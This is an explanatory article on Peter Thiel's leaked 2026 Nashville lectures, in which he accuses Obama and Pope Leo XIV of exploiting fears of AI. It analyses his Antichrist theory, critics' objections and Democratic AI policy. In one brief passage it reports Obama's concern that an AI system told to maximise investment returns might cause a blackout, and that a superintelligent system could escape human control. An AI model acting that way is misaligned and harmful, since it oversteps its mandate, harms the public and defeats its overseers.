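# Peter Thiel's accusation that Pope Leo XIV and Barack Obama exploit fears of AI

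## The Nashville lectures and what Thiel said in them

In two lectures in Nashville, Tennessee, on 28 September and 5 October 2026, the American investor Peter Thiel accused Barack Obama, the former US president, and Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church, of criticising artificial intelligence (AI) to make themselves popular. He told the audience that AI is unpopular and that people who come out against it hope to raise their own standing. He spoke behind closed doors, and the organisers had forbidden recording, but the news outlet Politico obtained recordings and published excerpts on 8 October. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, set out the accusation for Fortune magazine a week later.

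### The people and the rules in dispute

Thiel co-founded PayPal, the online payments company, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. He was also the first outside investor in Facebook, according to The Christian Post's *4 highlights from Peter Thiel’s leaked ‘Antichrist’ lectures* (2026). He is a conservative donor, and Tuddenham describes close ties to President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Hale (2026), in *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, says Thiel bankrolled Vance's business and political careers, though Hale's newsletter openly takes Leo's side.

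For about a year, Thiel has also toured with lectures on the Antichrist, a deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rises before the end of the world. He began in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and continued to Paris in January 2026 and Rome in March. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist gains world power by promising safety from technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, summarizes the figure as a regulator of technology and the climate.

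Leo XIV, an American from Chicago, became pope in May 2025. His first encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared in May 2026 and concerns the human person in the age of AI. He has also urged AI companies to build strong ethical guardrails into their models. Obama spoke about AI within a few weeks of the lectures. At a fundraiser in September 2026, he told Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, that the party should prepare a framework for a public conversation on AI policy in case it won back the House.

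A disagreement over AI regulation underlies the dispute about Leo's and Obama's motives. Regulation here means binding rules on how people build or use AI. A national law might require a developer to test a system before selling it, and a treaty might hold developers in many countries to the same limit. A company's own promise to be careful doesn't count as regulation, because the company can withdraw it. Thiel objects to binding rules on AI, especially international ones, because he thinks they lead to what he calls a "one world government".

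### Four Mondays at the Grand Lodge

Thiel gave the Nashville lectures on four consecutive Mondays: 28 September and 5, 12 and 19 October. The hosts were The Pamphleteer, a local publication on politics, business and culture, and Meriwether Academy. They sold tickets to the series for $100 through The Pamphleteer's online events page, *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*, and recommended attending all four evenings because each lecture built on the ones before. Doors opened at five, and Thiel was to speak from six to seven and take questions until eight.

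"Closed-door" is therefore slightly misleading if it suggests that attendance was by invitation. Anyone who found the page, paid, and brought photo identification matching the booking could expect to get in, although the hosts reserved the right to turn people away with a refund. The hosts declared the event off the record, banned devices during the programme, and withheld the address until shortly before each lecture.

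The lectures were held at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, a Masonic hall on Broadway in central Nashville. Motycka, in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*, covered the first night for the Nashville Scene, a local paper, and reported that the organisers barred journalists, pens and notebooks. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, attended and remembers the rules at the door being stricter than the emailed instructions had suggested. Guards collected notebooks, pens, glasses cases, tins of nicotine pouches, Bibles and make-up. Smiley's notebook was gone by the end of the evening. The rules do not seem to have put people off, since Motycka (2026), in *Thiel Becomes Nashville’s Edgiest Pastor*, reported that the second lecture was also "widely attended".

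Accounts from listeners who took no notes can be trusted for the gist of a two-hour evening, and perhaps for a striking phrase or two, but probably not for whole sentences. The recordings are the source to rely on for Thiel's exact words.

### How the words got out

The ban on recording failed on the first night. Motycka reports that the Scene had several full transcripts and recordings less than an hour after Thiel finished. Politico's recordings cover the lectures of 28 September and 5 October and are the source of the sentences about Obama and the pope. Someone also taped the last lecture, on 19 October, and Hale says the tape reached a Nashville reporter. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), by a hostile member of the audience, gives the most detailed account of the third lecture, on 12 October.

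The Nashville leaks are easy to confuse with an earlier one. On 20 October The Verge, a technology news site, published an analysis of Thiel's Antichrist lectures by David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University. Gibson also worked from leaked recordings, but The Christian Post notes that these had reached The Verge months earlier. The Nashville series was only three weeks old when the analysis appeared, so the recordings must come from earlier lectures.

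No full transcript of the Nashville lectures is public. Thiel's representatives did not respond to Politico's request for comment, and his side has neither confirmed nor disputed the wording. The quotations are unlikely to be seriously wrong, because at least two newsrooms have recordings from the opening of the series and either could expose the other's mistake. The context is harder to judge. Tuddenham gives both dates without saying on which night Thiel said each sentence, and readers cannot check what he said just before or after, whether he later qualified the charge, or whether the audience took a line as a joke.

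### The accusation in Thiel's words

Thiel said that many people know AI is "politically unpopular" and hope to use this "to boost their own popularity", and that "both Obama and the pope fall into this category." He also gave a more specific motive for each man, saying that "Obama knows the Democrats have no ideas, but they can at least oppose AI."

Thiel made a more serious charge against the pope than against Obama. In a passage aimed at *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said that Leo needed "something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals" and "found it in AI". It is fairly ordinary for a politician to take up a popular cause because his party is short of ideas, but a pope who wrote a book-length teaching on human dignity to draw attention away from abused children would be committing a grave deception. The accusation against Leo therefore needs better evidence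 than the one against Obama.

Thiel's words are also narrower than the headlines about them. Tuddenham writes of exploiting fears and capitalising on public anxiety, but in the sentences she quotes, Thiel talks about popularity and does not mention fear. "Exploit" is also her verb, where Thiel's was "leverage". People might dislike AI because they find it annoying or resent the companies that sell it, without being afraid, and a politician could gain from that dislike just as well. The headline version is still a fair summary of his attitude, given how much the rest of his theory has to do with fear.

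Thiel is also reported to have called opponents of AI obstacles to progress, but this phrase should be treated with the same care. *Peter Thiel, investisseur milliardaire dans la tech, durcit ses critiques*, a French report on the technology site Developpez.com, attributes the description to him without quotation marks. VisuNews paraphrases him as saying in the third lecture that people who campaign for AI regulation have crippled progress. Tuddenham, also in her own words, describes Thiel's Antichrist as a figure who halts technological progress. There is little doubt that Thiel holds this view, since three writers report similar ideas, two drawing on the Politico recordings and one on an evening in the hall. But none of them quotes him using the phrase or reports that he applied it to Obama or the pope by name.

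Thiel also criticized effective altruists in these lectures. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many of its members work on the dangers of AI. Thiel said its ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". This implies that they believe their own warnings, whereas he accused Obama and Leo of seeking popularity, which does not require believing them. So Thiel does not think that everyone who warns about AI is a cynic, and his accusation against Obama and Leo has to rest on something particular to them beyond the fact that they warn about AI.

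### The lectures of 12 and 19 October

The available accounts suggest that the second half of the series added little to the charge against Obama and the pope but widened the argument around it. According to VisuNews, on 12 October Thiel went back over a history in which public enthusiasm for science lasted until the atomic bomb, then gave way to fear and to officials whose job was to manage it. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Californian writer who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, as a present-day example of someone holding technology back. Thiel believed new financial instruments had suffered along with AI.

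Thiel then held out a fistful of cash, asked the audience what it was and what it was worth, remarked that money has only the value people see in it, and gave it to a listener who said they would take it. VisuNews found this tacky. His point was that freedom includes being able to give money to anyone for any reason, and that the Antichrist would end this by controlling financial transactions everywhere. Here Thiel was attacking regulation for its effects, and he did not address whether the regulators were sincere.

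Thiel ended the closing lecture, on 19 October, with an appeal to the city. According to Hale, he called Nashville "arguably the global capital of Protestantism", said its people had "a mild inferiority complex", and told them to get over it "and fight". Hale interprets this as recruitment against Leo XIV, and also reports that Thiel described the Catholic Church as a dubious ally. Hale's interpretation may be right, since Thiel had accused the pope of hiding behind AI and could hardly have missed the connection when he praised Nashville as the capital of Protestantism. But the closing lines that Hale quotes do not mention the pope, and instead urge listeners not to leave finance, technology and politics to people in other cities.

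Thiel did not identify the Antichrist in about six hours of lectures, which disappointed anyone who had come to hear him do so, according to Motycka in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*.

### Taking the accusation apart

What Thiel said about Obama and the pope sounds like a single charge, but it contains three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. AI is unpopular, so that a public figure can gain by opposing it.
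2. Obama and Leo XIV know this.
3. They speak about AI for that reason.

Opinion polls can test whether AI is "politically unpopular" if they measure more than dislike. A person can use a chatbot every day at work and still want laws to restrain the company behind it, while someone who detests AI may vote entirely on the price of housing. For Thiel's claim to hold, the dislike must be strong enough that voters reward those who speak up. Polls also need to distinguish wanting rules for AI from wanting to be rid of it, since voters can want the first without the second. Thiel talks of opposing AI, while Obama had asked for a plan and the pope for guardrails.

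Leo and Obama probably both know that AI is unpopular. A former president habitually follows public opinion, and someone in the Vatican has probably noticed too. But this does very little to prove that they exploit fears of AI, because Thiel himself told the audience that AI is unpopular, and anyone who has read a poll on the subject knows it.

The accusation depends on the claim about motive, and the most obvious evidence for that claim is weak. Obama and Leo spoke about AI when many people were uneasy about it. An opportunist would do that, but so would a sincere person, because public unease is a good reason for a politician or a pastor to address a subject, and the events that worry the public may worry them too. Suppose a listener initially thinks opportunism and sincerity are equally likely, and that an opportunist in Obama's position would speak up with a probability of 90% and a sincere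 man with a probability of 80%. Hearing Obama speak should then raise the listener's estimate of the probability of opportunism from 50% to about 53% (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.8). These figures are invented, but speaking up is weak evidence of opportunism as long as both kinds of people would probably have done it.

Better evidence would be something that an opportunist is likely to do and a sincere person is not. The best would be private, such as a memo recommending AI because it polls well, or an aide's recollection of the meeting where they chose the subject. Without that, timing would help. If a man was already talking about AI when few people minded it, popularity is a poor explanation of why he started, whereas a sudden interest just after the polls turned would support Thiel's accusation. Somebody who only wants applause also has no reason to tell a hostile audience that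 AI has benefits, or to keep to a position that annoys his own supporters. If the pope were using AI to distract people from a scandal, we would expect him to avoid mentioning the scandal himself and to talk about AI when the scandal was in the news. In the passages that have become public, Thiel offers none of this evidence and states the motive as a fact.

The word "because" is also ambiguous, since people usually have several reasons for what they do. Obama may think that AI needs rules and also see that the issue would help the Democrats. If that is all Thiel means, he is probably right, but the same could be said of nearly every politician on nearly every issue. The damaging version is that Obama and the pope would have kept quiet if they hadn't expected to gain popularity. Thiel's language about the pope, who "needed" something and "found it", suggests that he means this.

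Even a proven motive would not settle whether AI is dangerous or needs binding rules. A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof leaks stands to earn money from the repair, but that doesn't affect whether it leaks. Logicians treat concluding that a claim is false because the speaker has a bad motive as a form of *ad hominem* argument. Motive matters only when the listener cannot check the claim and has to take the speaker's word. A homeowner who can't climb a ladder is right to ask for a second opinion, and someone who worries about AI only because the pope does would have reason to worry less on learning that the pope did not mean it. But the arguments for AI's dangers and for binding rules do not depend on the word of Obama or Leo XIV. Other people make them, many with far more technical knowledge, and anyone can examine them. Nor would the two men's warnings be true just because they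 were sincere. The same reasoning applies to Thiel, who has made a great deal of money from technology but whose warning about a world government could still be correct.

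## Why Thiel links AI regulation to the Antichrist

Thiel expects people to become so afraid of what technology can do that they accept a single global authority to control it, and he thinks this authority would become a tyranny that no one could escape. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times, he called "one-world governance" the "default political solution" to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Joe Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, treats the remark as a strong clue to why Thiel gives the lectures. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost twenty-five years.

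Thiel was making this argument before the present quarrel over AI. Gazetteer SF's *The holy hypocrisy of Peter Thiel's Armageddon* lists versions he gave at the Hoover Institution in 2019, at Oxford in 2023 and in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in 2024. *Voyages to the End of the World*, from the November 2025 issue of the American religious journal First Things, and *The Pope and the Antichrist*, from July 2026 in the same journal, are the fullest statements in print. Thiel wrote both essays with Sam Wolfe.

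Neither essay discusses any law or treaty on AI, and the second mentions AI only once, in a list of things that frighten the young. Thiel and Wolfe set out the history and theology in the essays, and Thiel applied them to AI rules mainly in his lectures and interviews. Lichtenberg saw a regulator in the second essay, but that figure is much easier to find in the lectures.

### From Francis Bacon to the atomic bomb

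The first essay opens with Francis Bacon, the English statesman who argued in the early seventeenth century that experiments could give people power over nature. In his unfinished novella *New Atlantis* (1626), European sailors reach Bensalem, a Pacific island where a research college has built aircraft, submarines and weapons stronger than any in Europe. Thiel and Wolfe translate the island's name as "son of peace" or "son of safety". They argue that a wise islander called Joabin secretly rules Bensalem and is the Antichrist. They rely on a collection of hints and on the reasoning that a college with so many departments must have somebody in charge. Their later argument needs only the idea that, when people trusted science, a man who wanted to rule the world would have offered them more of it.

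In Thiel and Wolfe's account, the nineteenth century largely proved Bacon right. Jonathan Swift had mocked scientists in *Gulliver's Travels* for trying to extract sunbeams from cucumbers, but vaccines, telephones and the light bulb arrived, as did the machine gun and dynamite. Thiel and Wolfe say the old confidence in science ended at Los Alamos, where the United States built the atomic bomb. A 1946 propaganda film, *One World or None?*, presented United Nations control of atomic energy as the only alternative to death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, agreed that permanent peace required a world government. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy called for an international system that could settle disputes and let countries abolish their arms.

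Thiel thinks that since the atomic bomb, people no longer believe more science will make them safe, so the Antichrist has to promise safety by stopping science. He told his San Francisco audience that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*.

### The stagnation thesis

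Thiel thinks the fear did great damage even without a world government. He has argued for about two decades that scientific and technical progress has slowed since around the middle of the twentieth century, largely because of fear and regulation. In an interview with the psychologist Jordan Peterson, which appears in The Singju Post's *Why We Stopped Progressing*, he said that Western science advanced on many fronts in the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, and that it was probably speeding up. He also admitted that progress is hard to measure, since somebody has to decide how to weigh fast progress in AI against the lack of progress on dementia.

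Thiel's examples are that airlines retired Concorde, crewed space exploration stalled, and the war on cancer that Richard Nixon declared in 1971 is still not won. They come up again in *Pourquoi l'Église de Léon XIV dit non* (Gressani, 2026), a long interview with Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit priest and Vatican official who went through Thiel's Rome lectures point by point.

The slowdown is fairly plausible. American productivity has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the decades just before, apart from a burst around the turn of the century. The cause is much less certain. Researchers may have made the easier discoveries first, so that each new one takes more work, which would slow progress even in a country without fear of technology. The dates also fit Thiel's explanation poorly. Spadaro reports that he puts the slowdown in the 1970s, a quarter of a century after Hiroshima, and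 the jet airliner, the microchip and the moon landing all came in between. Perhaps fear takes a generation to turn into law, but then the bomb explains the slowdown less directly than the essay implies.

AI has a special place in Thiel's argument because of his concern about stagnation. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out his reasoning without endorsing it: the Antichrist would create a stagnant global state while claiming to bring peace and safety, and AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Someone who believes both claims will see strict AI rules as blocking the only promising way to avoid such a state, but could be fairly relaxed about strict rules in other areas, such as food colouring.

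### How fear turns into consent

Nobody today has an army that could conquer the world, but Thiel argues that one ruler could still gain control of it because people would hand it over. The first essay illustrates this with *Watchmen*, Alan Moore's comic of 1986–87, in which a billionaire named Adrian Veidt fakes an alien invasion and kills millions of people in New York. The terrified Americans and Soviets then set up a world government. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future".

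Thiel connects AI regulation to 1 Thessalonians 5:3, in which Paul warns that when people say "peace and safety", sudden destruction will come upon them. He reads the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. Seen and Unseen's *Peter Thiel and Antichrist* quotes an interview in which he said it has force in a world "where the alternative to peace and safety is Armageddon". On his reading, an official who wants to make AI safe and a climate negotiator are both using the words expected of the Antichrist.

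The verse doesn't mention the Antichrist, though. Thiel connects it to a passage in Paul's second letter about a "man of sin" who exalts himself above God. Even if the Antichrist will promise safety, most people who promise safety are not the Antichrist. Thiel would need some further sign to tell a would-be tyrant from a safety inspector, and in the essays he doesn't give one that could be applied to a regulator.

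He also doesn't deny the dangers. In an interview in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, he compared nuclear weapons to biblical fire and brimstone and said that people left to themselves might well destroy the world. Thiel and Wolfe turn the film's choice between one world and none into "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say that a Christian should answer "Neither" and hope for new miracles and new technologies. That answer is attractive, but somebody still has to decide what to do about a dangerous technology in the meantime. According to Reason, Thiel declined to offer a "systematic formula" in San Francisco and told people to think for themselves.

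### San Francisco, Paris and Rome

Thiel's four San Francisco lectures, each about two hours long, ended at the Commonwealth Club on 6 October 2025. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) drew on recordings of the sold-out event, which was supposed to be off the record, as Nashville would be a year later. Thiel called the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires of the Antichrist", people who argue for a world government to stop science. In Lichtenberg's explanation of the term, legionnaires don't know whom they serve, but they help to build treaties and agencies that a later tyrant could take over.

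In San Francisco, Thiel also linked the Antichrist to control of money. He asked how the Antichrist could move fast enough to take over the world within one lifetime. Money moves fast, he said, and he handed $200 to a member of the audience, much as he would hand out cash in Nashville. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile newsletter article that quotes the transcripts at length, reports that he described "an incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" that governments had built over the previous twenty-five years. His examples included the erosion of Swiss banking secrecy, the Patriot Act, and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments. He tied all this to Revelation 13:16–17, where nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

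This is the most concrete part of the theory, and Thiel has a point. A government that can block a payment anywhere can punish someone without sending soldiers, and officials built this capacity through technical agreements that few voters noticed. He said that PayPal had begun as a way to evade such controls and had partly come to cooperate with them. But his own example is not fully global, as he acknowledged, because the United States stays outside the Common Reporting Standard, under which other countries exchange information on bank accounts. The largest economy in the world could refuse to join, so the system looks more like cooperation between states, with America doing much of the enforcing, than like a single world government.

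In January 2026 Thiel went to the Institute of France in Paris, where, according to *Peter Thiel comes to Paris to speak about the Antichrist*, he was to address a working group of the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences on "the future of democracy". The group's 25 earlier guests had all been French, and the institute's chancellor heard of the invitation only at the last minute. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, describes the "end of modernity" as a wider theme of Thiel's talks in this period. Thiel treated bureaucracy, slow innovation and reliance on international bodies as signs that the Enlightenment's faith in reason and institutions was failing. La Vie des idées (2026) records that French critics called the Paris speech "technofascist".

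The Rome series began on 15 March 2026, a few streets from the Vatican, and paid more attention to the *katechon*. The Greek word means "that which restrains" or "he who restrains", and Paul uses it in the second letter to the Thessalonians for a mysterious force that holds back the man of sin. Christians have variously taken it to be the Roman Empire, the Church or lawful government in general. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who supported the Nazis, revived the idea in the twentieth century, and *Corrupting the Katechon* (Farrow, 2026) says that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Thiel described the katechon to Cowen as a "restraining force that holds back the totalitarian one-world state" (quoted in *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, Genealogies of Modernity).

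Thiel told the San Francisco audience that the United States was the natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the katechon, the force that restrains him, since a country strong enough to prevent a world state is also strong enough to become one. His theory is therefore more than a defence of American power, but it is hard to apply, because the same act, such as cutting a hostile bank out of SWIFT, could count as restraining the Antichrist or as helping to build his world state.

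Spadaro reports that in Rome Thiel gave a third world war a probability well below 20%, a just peace perhaps 20%, and an "unjust peace", which gives up freedom for calm, 60%. Someone could accept all three figures and still think a world government very unlikely, because an unjust peace doesn't require one. Spadaro's example of an unjust peace is the Yalta settlement of 1945, which left half of Europe under Soviet control while the world stayed divided between armed rivals.

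### What he takes from Soloviev, Girard and Benedict XVI

The idea of an Antichrist whom everybody likes comes from the Russian philosopher Vladimir Soloviev (Thiel spells it "Solovyov"). *A Short Story of the Anti-Christ* (Soloviev, 1900) imagines the twentieth century as the age of the last great wars. Its Antichrist is a pacifist and humanitarian who writes a best-seller, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, in which every conflict has a solution and nobody has to give anything up. Thiel takes from the story the idea that a world ruler would be popular and seem reasonable.

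He puts less emphasis on the ending, which Lichtenberg retells. The Antichrist calls a council and offers each branch of Christianity what it has always wanted, and most of the delegates accept. Then the leader of the remaining Orthodox believers asks him what he personally believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. A question about faith therefore exposes the Antichrist in the story, and a pope who favours AI rules could easily answer it.

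Thiel's account of why people might destroy themselves comes from René Girard, the French thinker who taught him at Stanford. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying one another, which makes them rivals, and that societies have traditionally released the tension by uniting against an innocent scapegoat. In his account, Christianity showed that the victim was innocent, which was a moral advance but also made scapegoating less effective at containing violence. Girard came to fear where unchecked rivalry could lead once states had nuclear weapons.

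Spadaro thinks Thiel has inverted Girard's theory. Girard wanted people to recognise scapegoating and stop, whereas Thiel, on Spadaro's reading, treats it almost as a tactic. It is strange for a student of Girard to single out a young Swedish activist as a servant of the Antichrist. Still, Girard should not take the blame for Thiel's politics, and Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds attempts to trace Thiel's right-wing views to Girard unconvincing.

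In the second First Things essay, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, believed he was living in the end times and mostly kept quiet about it. They cite a 1988 lecture in which he mentioned Soloviev's Antichrist, a 2018 interview in which he spoke of the "spiritual power of Antichrist", and a 2015 letter in which he told the Slovak politician Vladimír Palko that this power was expanding. Palko released the letter only after Benedict's death, and Inside the Vatican's *Letter 17, 2023, Fri, Jan 13* (2023) judged it quite authentic.

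They also argue that Benedict had in mind Hans Küng, a liberal theologian and former colleague at Tübingen, who hoped that a shared "World Ethos" among religions would bring peace among nations. Soloviev's Antichrist has an honorary degree from Tübingen, a detail Benedict mentioned more than once.

Readers disagree about how much of this is right. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that the quotations prove the main thesis, while the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. The claim about Küng is the weakest part, since it depends on what Benedict meant by a joke about a university. In the passages that Thiel and Wolfe quote, Benedict worried about society turning against Christian belief and punishing dissenters. He said nothing in them about regulating machines, so even if the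 whole thesis about Benedict is right, it doesn't support Thiel's view of AI rules.

### Catholic critics and sympathetic readers

Thiel's visit to Rome caused controversy before he had finished his lectures. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that the visit was organised by an Italian cultural association and the Cluny Institute, which belongs to the Catholic University of America. The National Catholic Reporter says that the Catholic universities first associated with the lectures later denied any official involvement. Members of the Italian parliament attacked Thiel's "scandalous ideas" and asked about their government's dealings with Palantir. Thiel later complained that a priest who had not attended had publicly wondered whether to burn him at the stake for heresy.

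*Avvenire*, the newspaper of the Italian bishops, complained that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". It also said that he does not believe humanity can be redeemed and would replace democracy with rule by a very rich elite. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and AI scholar who has advised two popes, called Thiel a political theologian "operating at the very heart of the Silicon Valley ecosystem" and described his thought as a radicalised form of Western individualism and competition. Bove quotes Benanti's essay, as does Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*. These objections concern the political consequences of Thiel's ideas, so a reader who shares his politics could dismiss them.

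Spadaro's objections are harder to dismiss because he argues from the text. He says Paul was writing to people who were waiting for Christ's return, and that the warning about "peace and safety" is aimed at those who complacently think they have everything under control. Paul did not object to peace itself, and he closed by telling his readers to encourage one another. Spadaro also compares Thiel's argument to a loaded question, because anyone who answers it by calling for caution or cooperation has used the Antichrist's vocabulary and so seems to confirm the theory. If no reply could count against the theory, no one can use it to work out which regulators to worry about.

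Spadaro credits Thiel with taking biblical prophecy seriously and agrees that peace can hide injustice. But he finds Christ and the poor nearly absent from the lectures, and he sees a contradiction in a man who claims to hold back the apocalypse while speeding up technology and fighting every rule on it. He adds that the theory suits Thiel's investments. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) draws on Girard to reach a related conclusion. Palaver traces the katechon to archaic, pre-Christian religion, and thinks sincere Christian faith and practice can restrain evil without the help of an empire.

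Thiel's defenders tend to play down the prophecy in his argument. Reason, a libertarian magazine, found the San Francisco lectures "surprisingly libertarian" and took the Antichrist to be a system of oppressive government more than a person. Much of what Thiel said supports this reading, including his complaints about financial surveillance and his worry that Vance is "too close to the Pope". He fears any fusion of church and state under one ruler, whichever side it comes from. Reason also noted that the reading fails in places, since Thiel sneered at "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the Cold War CIA for acting as a rogue agency.

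Lonsdale goes further and treats the Antichrist as a model. He suggests that an old story about world empires can help leaders think about new dangers, much as a player learning a complicated game starts with a rough idea of good strategy and improves it by playing. He admits that this is his own version of Thiel's lectures. It's a sensible defence of talking about the Antichrist at all, because readers don't have to take the prophecy literally. But it also gives up most of the authority that scripture was supposed to lend. And just as the player learns only by checking the rough idea against the results of the game, the model has to be checked against what has happened when countries regulated dangerous technologies together.

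### The argument without the Bible

A secular version of Thiel's case runs roughly as follows. Frightened people grant emergency powers that they would otherwise refuse, and governments tend to keep those powers after the emergency ends. A danger that crosses borders seems to call for a global authority. If a national government becomes tyrannical, its citizens can flee and other countries can outcompete it, but neither is possible under a world government. A tyrannical world government could last for centuries, so even a small chance of creating one deserves a great deal of weight.

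The last step in Thiel's argument is the strongest. Thiel and Wolfe illustrate it with *One Piece*, a Japanese comic in which a World Government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppressed technology much like ours. Bostrom, whom Thiel counts among the legionnaires, has also listed a repressive world regime among the existential risks, so the two men share at least this fear, though they disagree about what is likely to cause such a regime.

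Emergency powers often last too long, but they are not always permanent. The United States is still under a national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran. But Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, Congress let one of the best-known surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lapse in 2020, and lockdowns ended nearly everywhere after the Covid-19 pandemic.

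The weakest step in Thiel's argument is the one from shared rules to world government, and the main evidence against it is the history of nuclear weapons. Few technologies have frightened people more, yet eighty years of that fear have not produced a world government. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with control over dangerous atomic work, and the Soviet Union refused. Countries eventually created an agency that inspects nuclear sites and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which any member may leave on three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

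Aviation has had common rules since the Chicago Convention of 1944. The United Nations body that sets the standards cannot ground an aircraft, and a country can depart from a standard by giving notice. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about the Paris climate agreement. National parliaments and courts carry out its targets, and the United States has left it twice.

Nuclear power and supersonic flight fit the stagnation thesis better, because regulation helped hold both back. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, partly because of safety rules and partly because of high costs and weak demand for electricity. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land, which helped ruin the market for Concorde. But these were mostly decisions by one country, which can reverse them. An executive order in June 2025 set out to end the supersonic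 ban.

Thiel's best reply would be that AI differs from nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty survives with several countries outside it. But if one badly controlled AI system anywhere could cause a worldwide disaster, every country would have to join a treaty to prevent this. Enforcing it would require inspectors in every large data centre and some means of forcing a reluctant great power to admit them. An authority like that would be much closer to what Thiel fears than anything that came out of the atomic age, and people who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI ought to explain how they would limit the authority's powers. The reply does not apply to a national testing law, which needs no authority over other countries.

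Leaving AI unregulated would not remove the danger of tyranny either. Ross Douthat, the New York Times columnist who interviewed Thiel in 2025, suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. A major AI disaster would also frighten people far more than a testing requirement would. If fear makes people surrender their freedom, someone who shares Thiel's fear of world government might reasonably want modest rules early.

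## The charge against Obama and the politics of an unpopular technology

Thiel's remark about Obama seems to refer to the private fundraiser with Hakeem Jeffries on 10 September 2026. The New York Times reported the conversation three days later, using a partial transcript that Obama's office supplied. According to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026), Obama said that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He asked for a framework for public debate and wanted the Democratic Party's 2028 presidential hopefuls to treat AI as a central issue and have a clear plan for its safety and economic effects.

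The Associated Press report *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), published by Fortune, quotes more of the transcript. Obama suggested that a candidate should tell voters "Here's our plan for safety" and explain how the party would protect children. He said the candidate should also think "in very concrete ways" about where AI would displace workers and how the government would respond.

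None of this amounts to opposing AI. Thiel said that the Democrats had no ideas, but Obama was urging them to develop some. A sceptic could answer that calling for a plan is easier than writing one, and at the fundraiser Obama mostly named topics and left the details to others.

Obama was more specific later that month at Colgate University in New York State. InternetUA's *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the talk, says he could not rule out a superintelligent system escaping human control but worried more about fast technical progress combined with commercial pressure and a lack of regulation. For example, he said, an AI system told to maximise investment returns might cause a blackout if it calculated that doing so would help. He also feared that people would use AI to make new strains of smallpox or attack critical infrastructure. The Free Press Journal's *Obama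 Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation* adds that he called for federal safety laws and criticised the industry's voluntary standards.

Obama's office did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the fundraiser, and he does not appear to have replied to Thiel in public.

### Whether the Democrats had ideas

Some people on the Democratic side do oppose the expansion of AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described five progressives shaping a "confrontational" message in May. The most prominent was Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats and wants a moratorium on data centres, the large computing warehouses AI companies depend on. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause in developing advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs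 Development Pause* (2026). Thiel's description fits these two better than it fits Obama, although a moratorium is also an idea.

Individual Democrats had been making proposals for at least a year. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) reported that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had published a plan called "AI for America", with a trust fund that technology companies would pay for. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted workers to share in the profits when AI makes them more productive. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported that former officials from the Obama and Biden administrations started the American Innovation Policy Forum in July 2026 to develop a centre-left position before 2028.

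The Democrats lacked an agreed position. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized the party in August for not setting out its vision for AI and called this "a failure of leadership". Thiel therefore had a point about the party, but Obama had already made it to Jeffries more than two weeks before the first Nashville lecture.

### Obama's record since 2016

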